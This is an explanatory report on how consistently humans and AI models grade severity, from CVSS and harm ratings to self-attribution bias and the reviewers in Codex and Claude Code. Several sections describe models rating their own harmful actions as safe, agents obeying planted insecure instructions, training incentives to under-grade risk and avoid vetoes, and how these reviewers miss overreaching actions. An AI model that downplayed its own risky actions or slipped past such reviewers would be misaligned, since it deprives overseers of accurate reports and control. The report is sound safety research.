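The study measures agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the variation in the answers with the variation that random answers would produce. The coefficient was below 0.1 for Scope on all five flaws. For another metric, on the intercepted-traffic flaw, it was 0.75, although only about 60% of participants chose the correct answer. Most of the others chose the neighbouring answer, a nearby network. The coefficient counts that as a small disagreement, much as weighted kappa would.

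Nine months later, 59 of the participants regraded two of their four flaws, mixed in with two they had not seen. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one repeated flaw. Of the 118 repeated grades, 51 (43%) changed level, 24 down and 27 up, so the participants had not become noticeably stricter or more lenient overall.

These figures probably overstate the inconsistency for ordinary flaws, because the researchers looked for flaws that people disagree about and, where they had two of the same kind, repeated the one with less agreement. CVSS 4.0, published in November 2023, also removed the Scope question and gave the question about users three answers instead of two.

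Even with a formula, some people chose the level first. One participant thought a missing safety setting deserved a low score, so they said the attacker would need physical access to the machine, just to bring the score down. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how many answers participants got right, and experience made no difference in most of the triage studies either. People who consulted the official documents while grading did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read them.

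### Deadlines that no longer depend on the score

US federal agencies used to have patching rules tied to severity levels. According to Bright Defense's *CISA BOD 26-04 Accelerates Federal Patching*, a 2019 directive required them to fix flaws rated critical or high on internet-connected systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), replaced that directive on June 10, 2026.

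Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions instead:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public?
- Does the flaw appear in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every catalogued flaw, so an agency has to answer only the first. This removes most opportunities for agencies to disagree, but a wrong answer from CISA would affect all of them. The law firm Wiley Rein warns in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that information about automation and control may be incomplete or hard to verify.

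If a flaw gets the most serious answer to all four questions, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether anyone has already used it to break in. Agencies must start following the new deadlines by December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, announced in June that its matching rules would become mandatory on the same date, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. FedRAMP tells providers to assume that an attacker can automate the attack unless they have evidence otherwise.

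CVSS levels may still influence many decisions outside these rules. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% of participants said they used CVSS to decide which flaws to fix first.

### When people disagree about harmful content

Unlike a CVSS question, a question about whether a joke or an image is harmful may have no official answer. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a user who suggests looking for a "lynching tree" and a chatbot that cheerfully encourages them. About 16 of 23 Black raters called the exchange unsafe, compared with 9 of 25 White raters. The researchers picked this exchange as an illustration, so the gap may be unusually wide.

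Raters who disagree because of their values should agree more with people who share those values, while careless raters should disagree with their own group about as much as with anyone else. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found some evidence of shared values in five-point harm ratings of AI-generated images. Age, gender and ethnicity affected how harmful people found the images, and agreement among Black raters was 1.12 times their agreement with raters from other groups.

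In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (first titled *Nuanced Safety for Generative AI*), Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) examined how different groups used the scale in the same set of ratings. They measured ordering, meaning whether images were more likely to be unsafe with each step up the scale, and separation, meaning whether a group generally scored unsafe images higher than safe ones. They determined which images were unsafe in two ways, using the ratings of experts who followed written guidelines and those of the rest of the crowd.

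Latinx and East Asian raters matched the experts least closely in ranking images by severity, but they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. For East Asian raters, a score of 3 did not reliably indicate greater danger than a score of 1. They may have used the middle of the scale loosely, or they may have noticed differences in severity that the guidelines left out. Mishra and colleagues recommend examining the images themselves, because the two explanations can't be told apart from the statistics.

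Black raters had the lowest scores on both measures when compared with the rest of the crowd, but not when compared with the experts. Careless rating should have lowered their scores in both comparisons. A more likely explanation, which Mishra and colleagues also favour, is that the crowd overlooks some harms that Black raters recognise and the guidelines cover. A reference level set by majority vote would count their judgements of those harms as mistakes.

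Raters may disagree because some are more familiar with the material than others, not only because they hold different values or are careless. In a second dataset of 107,620 online comments, raters aged 18 to 24 matched the crowd's ratings most closely, possibly because they were more familiar with the slang and styles of attack on those websites.

People also struggle when a scale has too many levels. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 11,143 people rated 50,070 comments by answering ten questions, most with five possible answers. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reports that the corpus's developers merged the five answers about genocide into two after finding that people did not use them consistently. The current version also has only two answers for violence and dehumanisation, but keeps more for milder qualities such as disrespect.

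### What changes when a model rates the same content again

*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reran its safety judge three times on the same outputs, and the average safety scores barely changed for most of the judged models.

Stable averages can hide many changes in individual grades. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a judge that compares the quality of chatbot answers. The total score moved by about one point, while 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models compare each pair of conversations three times. The most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times for only 61.3% of the pairs.

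Both studies tested judgements of quality. There is little published evidence on how often a single harm grade changes between identical runs, although this matters most to a system that grades one action at a time.

A model can also make the same mistake repeatedly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that sampling randomness caused 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variation in 11 models' essay scores. Setting the temperature to zero removed that variation but left each model's average strictness almost unchanged. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that several judges gave near-maximum harm scores to replies that promised a step-by-step guide and then stopped. One judge gave these replies an average of 0.961 out of 1, even though it was instructed to treat them as harmless.

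### How wording and scale length change a model's grades

Changing the instructions can change a model's grades much more than repeating the run. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts based on the same definition of harm and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model classified between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, depending on the prompt. Most of the variation came from differences in phrasing between prompts with the same structure, such as describing the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" rather than a "senior AI safety evaluator".

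Most of this sensitivity involved copyright. Across the six models whose responses Sonnet graded, the harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points between prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, enough to account for roughly four-fifths of the average variation. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by only 4.3 points, but that is large relative to its average of 5.5%. Sonnet graded no harassment responses as harmful under any prompt, so the lack of variation in that category is not good evidence of consistency. The study had no human reference, so it can't show which prompt was most accurate.

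Evaluators can disagree more about harmful responses than about the rest. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight evaluators the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models under attack. All eight agreed on 928 responses, or 89%, but they split on 39 of the 48 that a human annotator labelled harmful. The overall agreement came mostly from obvious refusals.

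Some of the evaluators measured different things. One checked only whether the model had refused, while others judged whether the text was unsafe or whether it did what the attacker asked. The human labels are a limited reference because they came from one person, but the disagreement between evaluators doesn't depend on them.

A model given more scale points does not always grade more finely. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested general judgements, people and models agreed most on a 0–5 scale and least on a 0–10 scale. Wan and colleagues found that a judge grading harm from 0 to 10 mostly chose 0 or 10, so moving the cut-off made little difference. On a 1–5 scale, the judge chose middle scores more often, and 4.6% of responses counted as harmful with a cut-off of 3, compared with 1.3% with a cut-off of 5.

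Sachdeva and Boudol found a similar problem when nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered the hate-speech questions. On a working scale, each answer in turn should become the most likely as comments get worse. For violence, genocide and dehumanisation, the models tended to skip some middle answers. They still agreed well with each other about violence (alpha 0.758), so high agreement did not show that every level of the scale was useful.

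Models can also agree on the order of harms without agreeing on the levels. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety test for robots, used two models to score hazards independently from 1 to 10, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.94. It then averaged the scores and divided the averages into four levels, with boundaries at 4, 7 and 8.5. The correlation doesn't show whether the two models' separate scores would have fallen in the same levels. Three people ranked the two hazards in each of 30 pairs from different levels, and their majority vote matched the levels' order 93.3% of the time. This supports the order but doesn't test where the boundaries should be.

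### Adding a level for contested cases

Some safety classifiers have a middle level for content that people might reasonably disagree about. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models that label text safe, controversial or unsafe. The Qwen team trained stricter and looser versions of the classifier on one half of the data and ran them on the other half. The team marked text as controversial when the versions gave it conflicting labels. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

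Whoever deploys the classifier can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). This is useful because test sets differ in what they label unsafe. On Aegis, a test of user requests, the largest model scored 91.4 out of 100 on an accuracy measure in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another such test, from OpenAI, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

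The reported average of 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each of the seven English tests of user requests. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing classifier that doesn't offer a choice of modes. A deployer has to choose a mode without knowing which definition of harm each new case calls for, so 86 is probably the more realistic figure.

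The middle level lets an organisation change its policy without retraining the model, and it identifies cases that a person could review. But someone still has to decide what happens to those cases, and the classifier needs two boundaries instead of one. The label also combines text that people judge differently because their values differ with text that is difficult for the classifier. Two versions of one model may label the same text differently for either reason.

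### Do models grade some groups' harms lower?

Some evidence suggests that models treat comments about different groups unevenly. Sachdeva and Boudol compared the nine models' ratings of up to 5,990 comments with a scale based on human ratings. All nine judged comments hateful more readily than the median person did. After adjusting for each model's general strictness, most were less likely than expected to give the more hateful answer when a comment targeted gay people, and all nine were more likely to do so when it targeted Muslims. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally gave lower ratings than expected and the less capable ones gave higher ratings.

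These results do not establish that models take equal harms to gay people less seriously. The comparison depends on the human ratings, so models would also look lenient if people had been unusually strict about comments targeting gay people. Each model rated each comment only once, and the comments about different groups were different texts. A test that changed only the group named in each comment would give stronger evidence.

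There is less evidence on consistency across languages. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether chatbot responses were safe, in English and five other languages. For questions about violence and similar harms, each model's agreement with itself across languages had an alpha between 0.37 and 0.80. For advice in areas such as finance, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for five of the models. The sixth, GPT-4o Mini, gave the same verdict every time, so alpha could not be calculated.

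Four of the six models gave matching verdicts across languages more often for advice than for violence, although Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that models are less reliable on advice. Cohere's Command-A model gave matching verdicts 98.7% of the time on advice, but its alpha was only 0.09. Alpha was low because the model rarely called any advice unsafe, which can also push kappa towards zero. With so few unsafe verdicts, the study can't show whether these models would recognise bad advice equally well in every language.

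The study also did not rerun any text unchanged, so some differences between languages may be ordinary variation between runs. It measured how often verdicts changed, not whether they became more lenient, so it is not evidence that models grade harms lower in Hindi or Arabic than in English.

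## Does a model grade its own action more leniently?

In a March 2026 study, language models often rated an action as safer or more correct when the conversation showed it as something they had just done than when they judged the same action in a fresh conversation. Some newer models also accept their own faulty code more often than other models' faulty code, even when nothing in the conversation indicates who wrote it. Agents might also learn to give low grades because high ones interrupt their work. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

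### One action, three conversations

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran what amounts to a swap test on authorship. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared:

| Condition | What the model has in front of it when it gives the rating |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | The action, in a message from the user, with no sign that the model produced it |
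| Same turn | Its own unfinished reply, in which it has just produced the action |
| Later turn | The action as its own earlier reply, then a request from the user to rate it |

The study reports on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. (Its methods section lists eleven.)

In one coding task, the models wrote patches (small code changes) for real software issues from SWE-bench, a public collection. They then rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible.

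In another experiment, the researchers planted comments in the code that urged the model to do something insecure. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked it how risky each patch was and whether to approve it.

The computer-use tasks included 200 written scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. The researchers also used a simulated company in which an AI assistant handles email, faces replacement, and can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

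### How much the ratings changed

For code correctness, Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. Their measure, AUROC, is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, a researcher tries every possible cut-off and plots the share of good patches it accepts against the share of bad ones. The area under the curve has a simpler meaning:

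AUROC = P(good patch rated higher) + ½ × P(both rated the same)

Here the two patches are a passing one and a failing one, each chosen at random. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, meaning the models put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order, counting ties as half. It was 0.89 (about 11 pairs in 100) in the same turn and 0.92 (about 8 in 100) in a later turn.

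If self-attribution had added two points to every rating, the order of the patches would have stayed the same, and so would AUROC. AUROC dropped, so the ratings of bad patches must have risen more than those of good ones. A uniform shift wouldn't change AUROC, but it would still matter if an agent's responses depend on fixed thresholds. For example, if a system asks a person about any action rated 6 or above for risk, it will run an action whose rating falls from 7 to 5 without asking.

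In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch that had followed the planted instructions. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as frequent as reversals in the opposite direction.

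It isn't clear whether the bias is worse when the model grades its action in the same turn or in a later one. The study concludes that the bias is strongest in the same turn, where AUROC was lowest, but approvals of unsafe patches rose most in a later turn. OpenHands' self-labelling is closer to the same-turn condition because the model writes the label and the command in one request.

An earlier version of the research, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a smaller typical effect. After the researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

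### Why "you wrote this" has little effect

Khullar and colleagues also varied whether the fresh-conversation prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, attributed it to another model, or didn't mention who wrote it. A model's average risk rating usually varied by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale across these versions. Moving the patch into the model's own turn had a much larger effect.

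A chat model's input marks which passages came from the user and which from the assistant. A user's message can claim "You wrote this" about a patch, but the rest of the input still looks like a request to check somebody's work. When the patch is in the assistant's turn, the rating continues a text in which the assistant has already chosen that patch. The models' training probably contains few conversations in which an assistant offers a solution and then calls it dangerous. Khullar and colleagues similarly suggest that the earlier output acts as a commitment, but they leave the mechanism to future research.

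When the researchers put one model's patch into another model's turn, the ratings usually moved much less, so where the text appears can't be the whole explanation. The model also seems to respond to something in the text that fits its own way of writing.

Research on self-correction has found a similar pattern. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models miss errors in their own output that they correct when the same error comes from an outside source. This happened in 41.4% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the average across fourteen open models was 64.5%, and that adding the word "Wait" after the error cut that rate by 89.3%. The models could evidently find these errors but didn't check for them unprompted. The same remedy may not work for severity grades,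 because Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a judgement and still got a lenient one.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning in the code-risk task didn't consistently reduce the bias either, though the bias weakened in some cases. The software removes that reasoning from the conversation afterwards, so the action may look less like a direct result of the text that remains.

### Why tests on other models' actions miss the bias

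Developers often test a grader on a fixed set of examples because they can label it once and reuse it. The set usually contains actions by people or other models, which researchers call off-policy. When an agent grades itself, all the actions are its own, or on-policy.

In the code-correctness task, AUROC was 0.99 on another model's patches, even when the prompt presented them as the grader's own work. On the grader's own patches, it was 0.89 or 0.92. A developer who used the 0.99 figure to choose a cut-off would let through more bad patches than planned.

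The study is inconsistent about which models these figures describe. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, but the matching figure's caption says that GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the comparison changes the grader as well as the author. A broader comparison avoids this problem. The researchers had each model rate its own patches and the other models', and compared every rating with the same model's rating in a fresh conversation. The inflation occurred mostly when a model rated its own work.

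Fixed examples do sometimes show the bias. Ratings also fell in the 200 computer-use scenarios, even though the models hadn't produced the actions. The results for essays on ethical dilemmas are harder to interpret. The main text says models usually rated the same essay as less harmful when the prompt presented it as their own, but an appendix table shows that seven of ten gave harsher ratings, by up to 2.4 points.

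### How it differs from favouritism and concealment

Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose or praise its own outputs over those of other models. It can occur because the model favours familiar wording, or because it is a stronger model whose answers may be better. Neither wording nor quality can explain the results here, because both sides of each comparison used the same action. The researchers' online summary, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, adds that in fresh conversations models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than others'.

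The bias is also not good evidence of deliberate concealment. Safety researchers worry that a model with hidden aims might recognise its own dangerous action and report it as harmless. Khullar and colleagues think it very unlikely that the models they tested were doing this. But a wrong grade misleads the person who relies on it whether or not the model intended to deceive, so a developer who has ruled out hidden aims still can't trust the model's self-grading.

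### Limits of the study

Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and short tasks. They did not test long sessions with many turns, or sessions in which software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. A summary might weaken the bias by removing the model's original wording. They also had few examples of models taking extremely harmful actions without heavy prompting.

Some study design choices could make the effect look larger or smaller than it would be in practice. In the computer-use tasks, the researchers left out cases in which the model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or did something safer instead, so the ratings cover only cases in which it went along with the scenario. In the same-turn condition, they reused actions from runs in which they hadn't asked for a rating, which they think may have reduced the bias.

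All the models are also at least a year old, and no published study appears to have repeated the full experiment on newer ones.

### What other experiments have found

The nearest thing to a replication is Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The same model looked for the errors, either with the full history of the work or in a fresh session that contained only the finished piece. The score below, F1, combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors that the model found:

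| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished piece only | 28.6% |
| One review with the full history | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Second review with the full history | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review with the full history, but its small lead over a single review could be due to chance (p = 0.26). Song reported a significant advantage over both in the first version of the paper. The revised version drops one run because most of that run's recorded findings also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

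This is weak evidence against self-attribution bias, because Song had added the errors and the model was not judging its own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues found the largest effect when models judged mistakes they had made themselves.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got a different result when they told models whose work they were rating. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ideas from a shared list of 200 and rated one another's choices. Because the models hadn't written the ideas, they couldn't recognise their own style. They scored selections labelled "your own selection" about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those labelled "another language model", whoever had made them. Without labels, the models' preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers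 adjusted for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness and excluded two judges that mostly used two neighbouring scores.

The disagreement with Khullar and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. A shift of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, while the half-point limit in the earlier study is 5% of its scale. Both results are consistent with a small effect of stated authorship, which could be a little stronger for matters of taste.

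Evidence from other tasks is mixed:

- *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that telling a grader that Claude had written a transcript changed scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 for that model and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism.
- In *Who Flips?* (2026), models were more likely to abandon an answer when the prompt said that the argument against it was their own. The increase averaged 7.1 percentage points, and all seven models showed it.
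- Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, showed models 200 failures with no clear cause and told them either that they had acted or that they were auditing. In failures between two agents, GPT-5.1 blamed outside causes as the actor and the agent as the auditor in 23% of cases, and did the reverse in 3%. When the failure was between an agent and a human user, the figures were only 5% and 1%.

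Agents can also seem to excuse themselves when something else explains their answers. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents along a chain of companies had to work out where a defect began. In one version, GPT agents were right 13.4% of the time when the defect began in their own company and 44.3% when it began elsewhere. But an agent close to the source receives material that already contains the defect, so it blames whoever sent it. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared agents at the same distance from the source.

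### Leniency in a fresh conversation

More recent work raises doubts about whether a fresh conversation removes the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models review their own and each other's code. The test included 109 faulty solutions from each model, each paired with a correct solution by the same model to the same request. Every review took place in a fresh session, and the researchers removed anything that identified which model wrote the code. The reviewers could write and run tests.

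| Reviewer | Accepted its own faulty code | Accepted other models' faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

The other four models showed no clear difference. The three GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code (14–34%) than of other authors' (45–61%). They were bad at telling faulty code from correct code regardless of who wrote it, and mainly applied a more lenient threshold to their own.

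A model may grade its own code more leniently because the code is familiar. It may also misunderstand an instruction when writing the code and repeat the misunderstanding when reviewing it, which would make it lenient without any favouritism. Some of the smaller gaps could also arise because a strong model's mistakes are harder for any reviewer to notice.

These results also suggest that an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh conversation is unusually good, since the reviewers in this test were right only 53% of the time. SWE-bench is an old public collection, so the models that Khullar and colleagues tested may have seen some of the solutions in training. Cuadron and Gupta also used faulty code that its author could test before submitting, which probably removed the obvious mistakes.

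Data from working projects don't show that review bots are more lenient on code from their own product. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that three of four bots left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on code from their own product than on code from other products. The fourth showed almost no difference. However, more comments don't necessarily mean stricter judgement, and the two groups of code may have differed in size or difficulty.

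All of this evidence concerns whether code is correct, and none of these later studies asked a model to grade how much harm its own action could do.

### Would training reward a low grade?

Self-attribution bias requires no incentive, but training could also give an agent an incentive to grade low. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and a HIGH grade stops the work until a person approves it, attempts with lower grades will finish more often because the person may refuse. Training then strengthens the habit of giving lower grades, even if the agent doesn't plan this or understand why it works.

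Let V be the reward for finishing, a the chance that the person approves the action, and c the cost of waiting. Let p be the chance that training detects a wrong grade, and L the penalty for one. By grading a dangerous action LOW, the agent gains on average:

(1 − a)V + c − pL

If V is 1, a is 0.9 and c is 0.05, a low grade gains the agent 0.15 before any penalty. With a penalty of 1, training would have to detect more than 15% of wrong grades to make honest grading the better strategy. But if the training environment approves every action immediately, a is 1 and c is 0, so a low grade gains nothing. A large penalty for harm could also teach the agent to over-grade. Whether the incentive exists therefore depends on how the developer trains the agent.

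*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more generally that a capable agent with almost any goal has some reason to reduce a person's power to veto its actions. This reason affects behaviour only if the agent has a worthwhile way to do so, and the argument can't be used to predict which way the agent would choose. Lowering a risk label would be one of the easier ways.

Experiments support parts of the argument. *The Oversight Game* (2025) trained one language model to choose between acting and asking, while another, playing the human, learned when to trust it and when to check. Rewards can therefore shape a model's choice to ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models made the right choice about 90% of the time when they had permission to act, but only 65% to 80% of the time when they lacked permission and had to ask. The range depends on how the researchers classified the models' questions,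 so it doesn't show how often the models acted without asking.

Reports to overseers can also become rarer during training. In tests of the model *Avalon-M1* (2026), the share of runs in which an agent reported to the evaluations team fell from 77% early in reinforcement learning to 0% near the end. Other safety metrics did not decline the same way. The share of agents that reported a doctored safety document to a regulator fell from 68% to about 37% and then returned to 68%. The decline in reports to the evaluations team fits the incentive argument, but it doesn't show that agents stopped because reporting had lowered their reward.

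Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took actions that their internal signals marked as risky. The company speculates that finishing the user's task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk, and it traced some of this behaviour to training data that had reinforced it. The investigation did not test whether the model would also give these actions a lower severity grade. Training can also teach agents to flag their own misconduct, as *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* describes.

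A direct test could vary the grade at which the system asks a person. Researchers would train two copies of an agent with the same definitions of LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH. The first copy's system would ask about actions graded MEDIUM or HIGH, and the second's only about those graded HIGH. If interruptions drive the grades down, the first copy should call too many MEDIUM actions LOW, and the second should call too many HIGH actions MEDIUM. Self-attribution bias alone should affect both copies in the same way.

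## How well do the reviewers built into coding agents sort actions?

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can both send risky actions to a reviewer. In the companies' own tests, the reviewers stopped fewer than 1% of harmless actions, but let through about 10% (Codex) and 17% (Claude Code) of the actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

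### How Codex Auto-review works

By default, the Codex sandbox gives the agent no network access and lets it write only to the project folder and temporary directories. According to OpenAI, the reviewer handles only requests to do more than this, such as to run a command with wider permissions, reach a blocked network address, edit files outside those folders, open a new website or use an outside tool that needs approval.

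The sandbox therefore makes the first decision by a fixed rule based on where an action takes effect, which is only a rough guide to harm. For example, an agent could delete a day's work from the project folder without review, although the sandbox keeps the project's saved version history read-only.

The reviewer receives the shortened conversation, which includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. According to *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), the reviewer then separately judges the action's risk (low, medium, high or critical) and how clearly the user has authorised it (unknown, low, medium or high). ("Guardian" is an earlier name for the reviewer.) In a sample record, the agent tries to give an account administrator rights, and the reviewer grades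 this as high risk with low authorisation and denies it.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the response to each risk level:

| Risk level | Response |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | Runs if the policy allows it |
| High | Runs only if the user has authorised it clearly enough and no rule forbids it |
| Critical | Denied |

Grading errors matter most at the boundaries between medium and high and between high and critical. A high-risk action graded as medium can run without clear authorisation, and a user's request can be enough to allow a critical action that the reviewer grades as high.

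The reviewer doesn't ask the user directly about an action, whatever level it assigns. After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reason and an instruction to find a safer way or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still deny it.

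### How often the Codex reviewer is wrong

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times. The researchers call the snapshot illustrative because the proportions depend on the task and the sandbox settings.

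These counts don't show whether the reviewer was right. To estimate how often it blocks harmless actions, the researchers used requests from March 2026 that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. If the users were right to approve these requests, its false-block rate, the share of harmless actions it stops, was about 0.9%. That assumption is generous, since people approve many such requests out of habit.

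Dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so the researchers relied partly on invented cases to measure the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions a reviewer lets through. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overreached, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible, so its miss rate was 9.7%.

It did better against prompt injection, the use of hostile text to try to take control of the agent. It denied 99.3% of cases in three attack categories, but 90.2% when the researchers added categories such as deleting or tampering with data. The researchers say it allowed most of the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that they often agreed with that judgment. If so, part of the higher miss rate reflects disagreement about where serious harm begins, and the reference labels may have been too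 strict.

A third test gave a success rate of 96.1%, but it counted a run as a success if the reviewer rejected any action in it. This is easier than catching a particular action, so the rate isn't comparable with the others.

If all seven denials in the snapshot were correct and the 9.7% miss rate applied, the reviewer would have let through less than one dangerous action among the 720. But that miss rate comes from invented cases, which may be easier or harder than real ones, and the estimate excludes any harm done inside the sandbox.

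The published rates may also be out of date. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer used GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. According to *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), Codex's code switched from that model's name to a dedicated reviewer name on 16 April, two weeks before OpenAI published the results. It's unclear whether the model itself changed too.

Rewording the reviewer's instructions can change how it classifies actions, as in the tests of harm judges. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a reworded prompt on 9 July and withdrew it four days later because the reviewer had started treating ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft.

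On 5 August, OpenAI made the reviewer's defaults more cautious for models with strong hacking skills, according to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026). Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that in mid-November OpenAI was still changing what the reviewer receives.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's equivalent is called auto mode. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes that an action can take:

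1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that match the user's own permission rules, unless a rule is so broad that it would let almost any code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

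The two products differ in which actions they review. Codex can run a shell command without review if the command stays inside the sandbox, but auto mode reviews shell commands even when they affect only the project, unless a user's rule already allows them.

On the third route, a fast filter outputs a single word, yes or no, on whether to block the action. It has instructions to block when in doubt. If the output is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. This saves time and money because most actions never need the second step.

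The reviewer decides whether to block or allow an action, without assigning a severity level. It checks the action against more than twenty rules about what to block, then against a list of exceptions, and then considers what the user asked for. The blocking rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work.

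In Anthropic's original design, the reviewer received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and left out tool results because they may contain hostile text. Codex gives its reviewer both. In Anthropic's tests, adding them made the reviewer worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a longer transcript gives the agent's account more influence. That result may not apply to Codex, which uses a different model and prompt.

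When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and hands control to the user. If no user is present, the process ends.

### Error rates after each stage

Anthropic tested the reviewer, then running on its Sonnet 4.6 model, on three sets of actions. The real actions came from its employees' sessions.

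| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fast filter | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage uses reasoning to review only the actions that the filter flagged, so it can release actions but can't catch any that the filter missed. It released about 95% of the flagged harmless actions (8.1 of the 8.5 percentage points), which made the reviewer much less disruptive, but it also released about 11% of the overreaching actions that the filter had caught.

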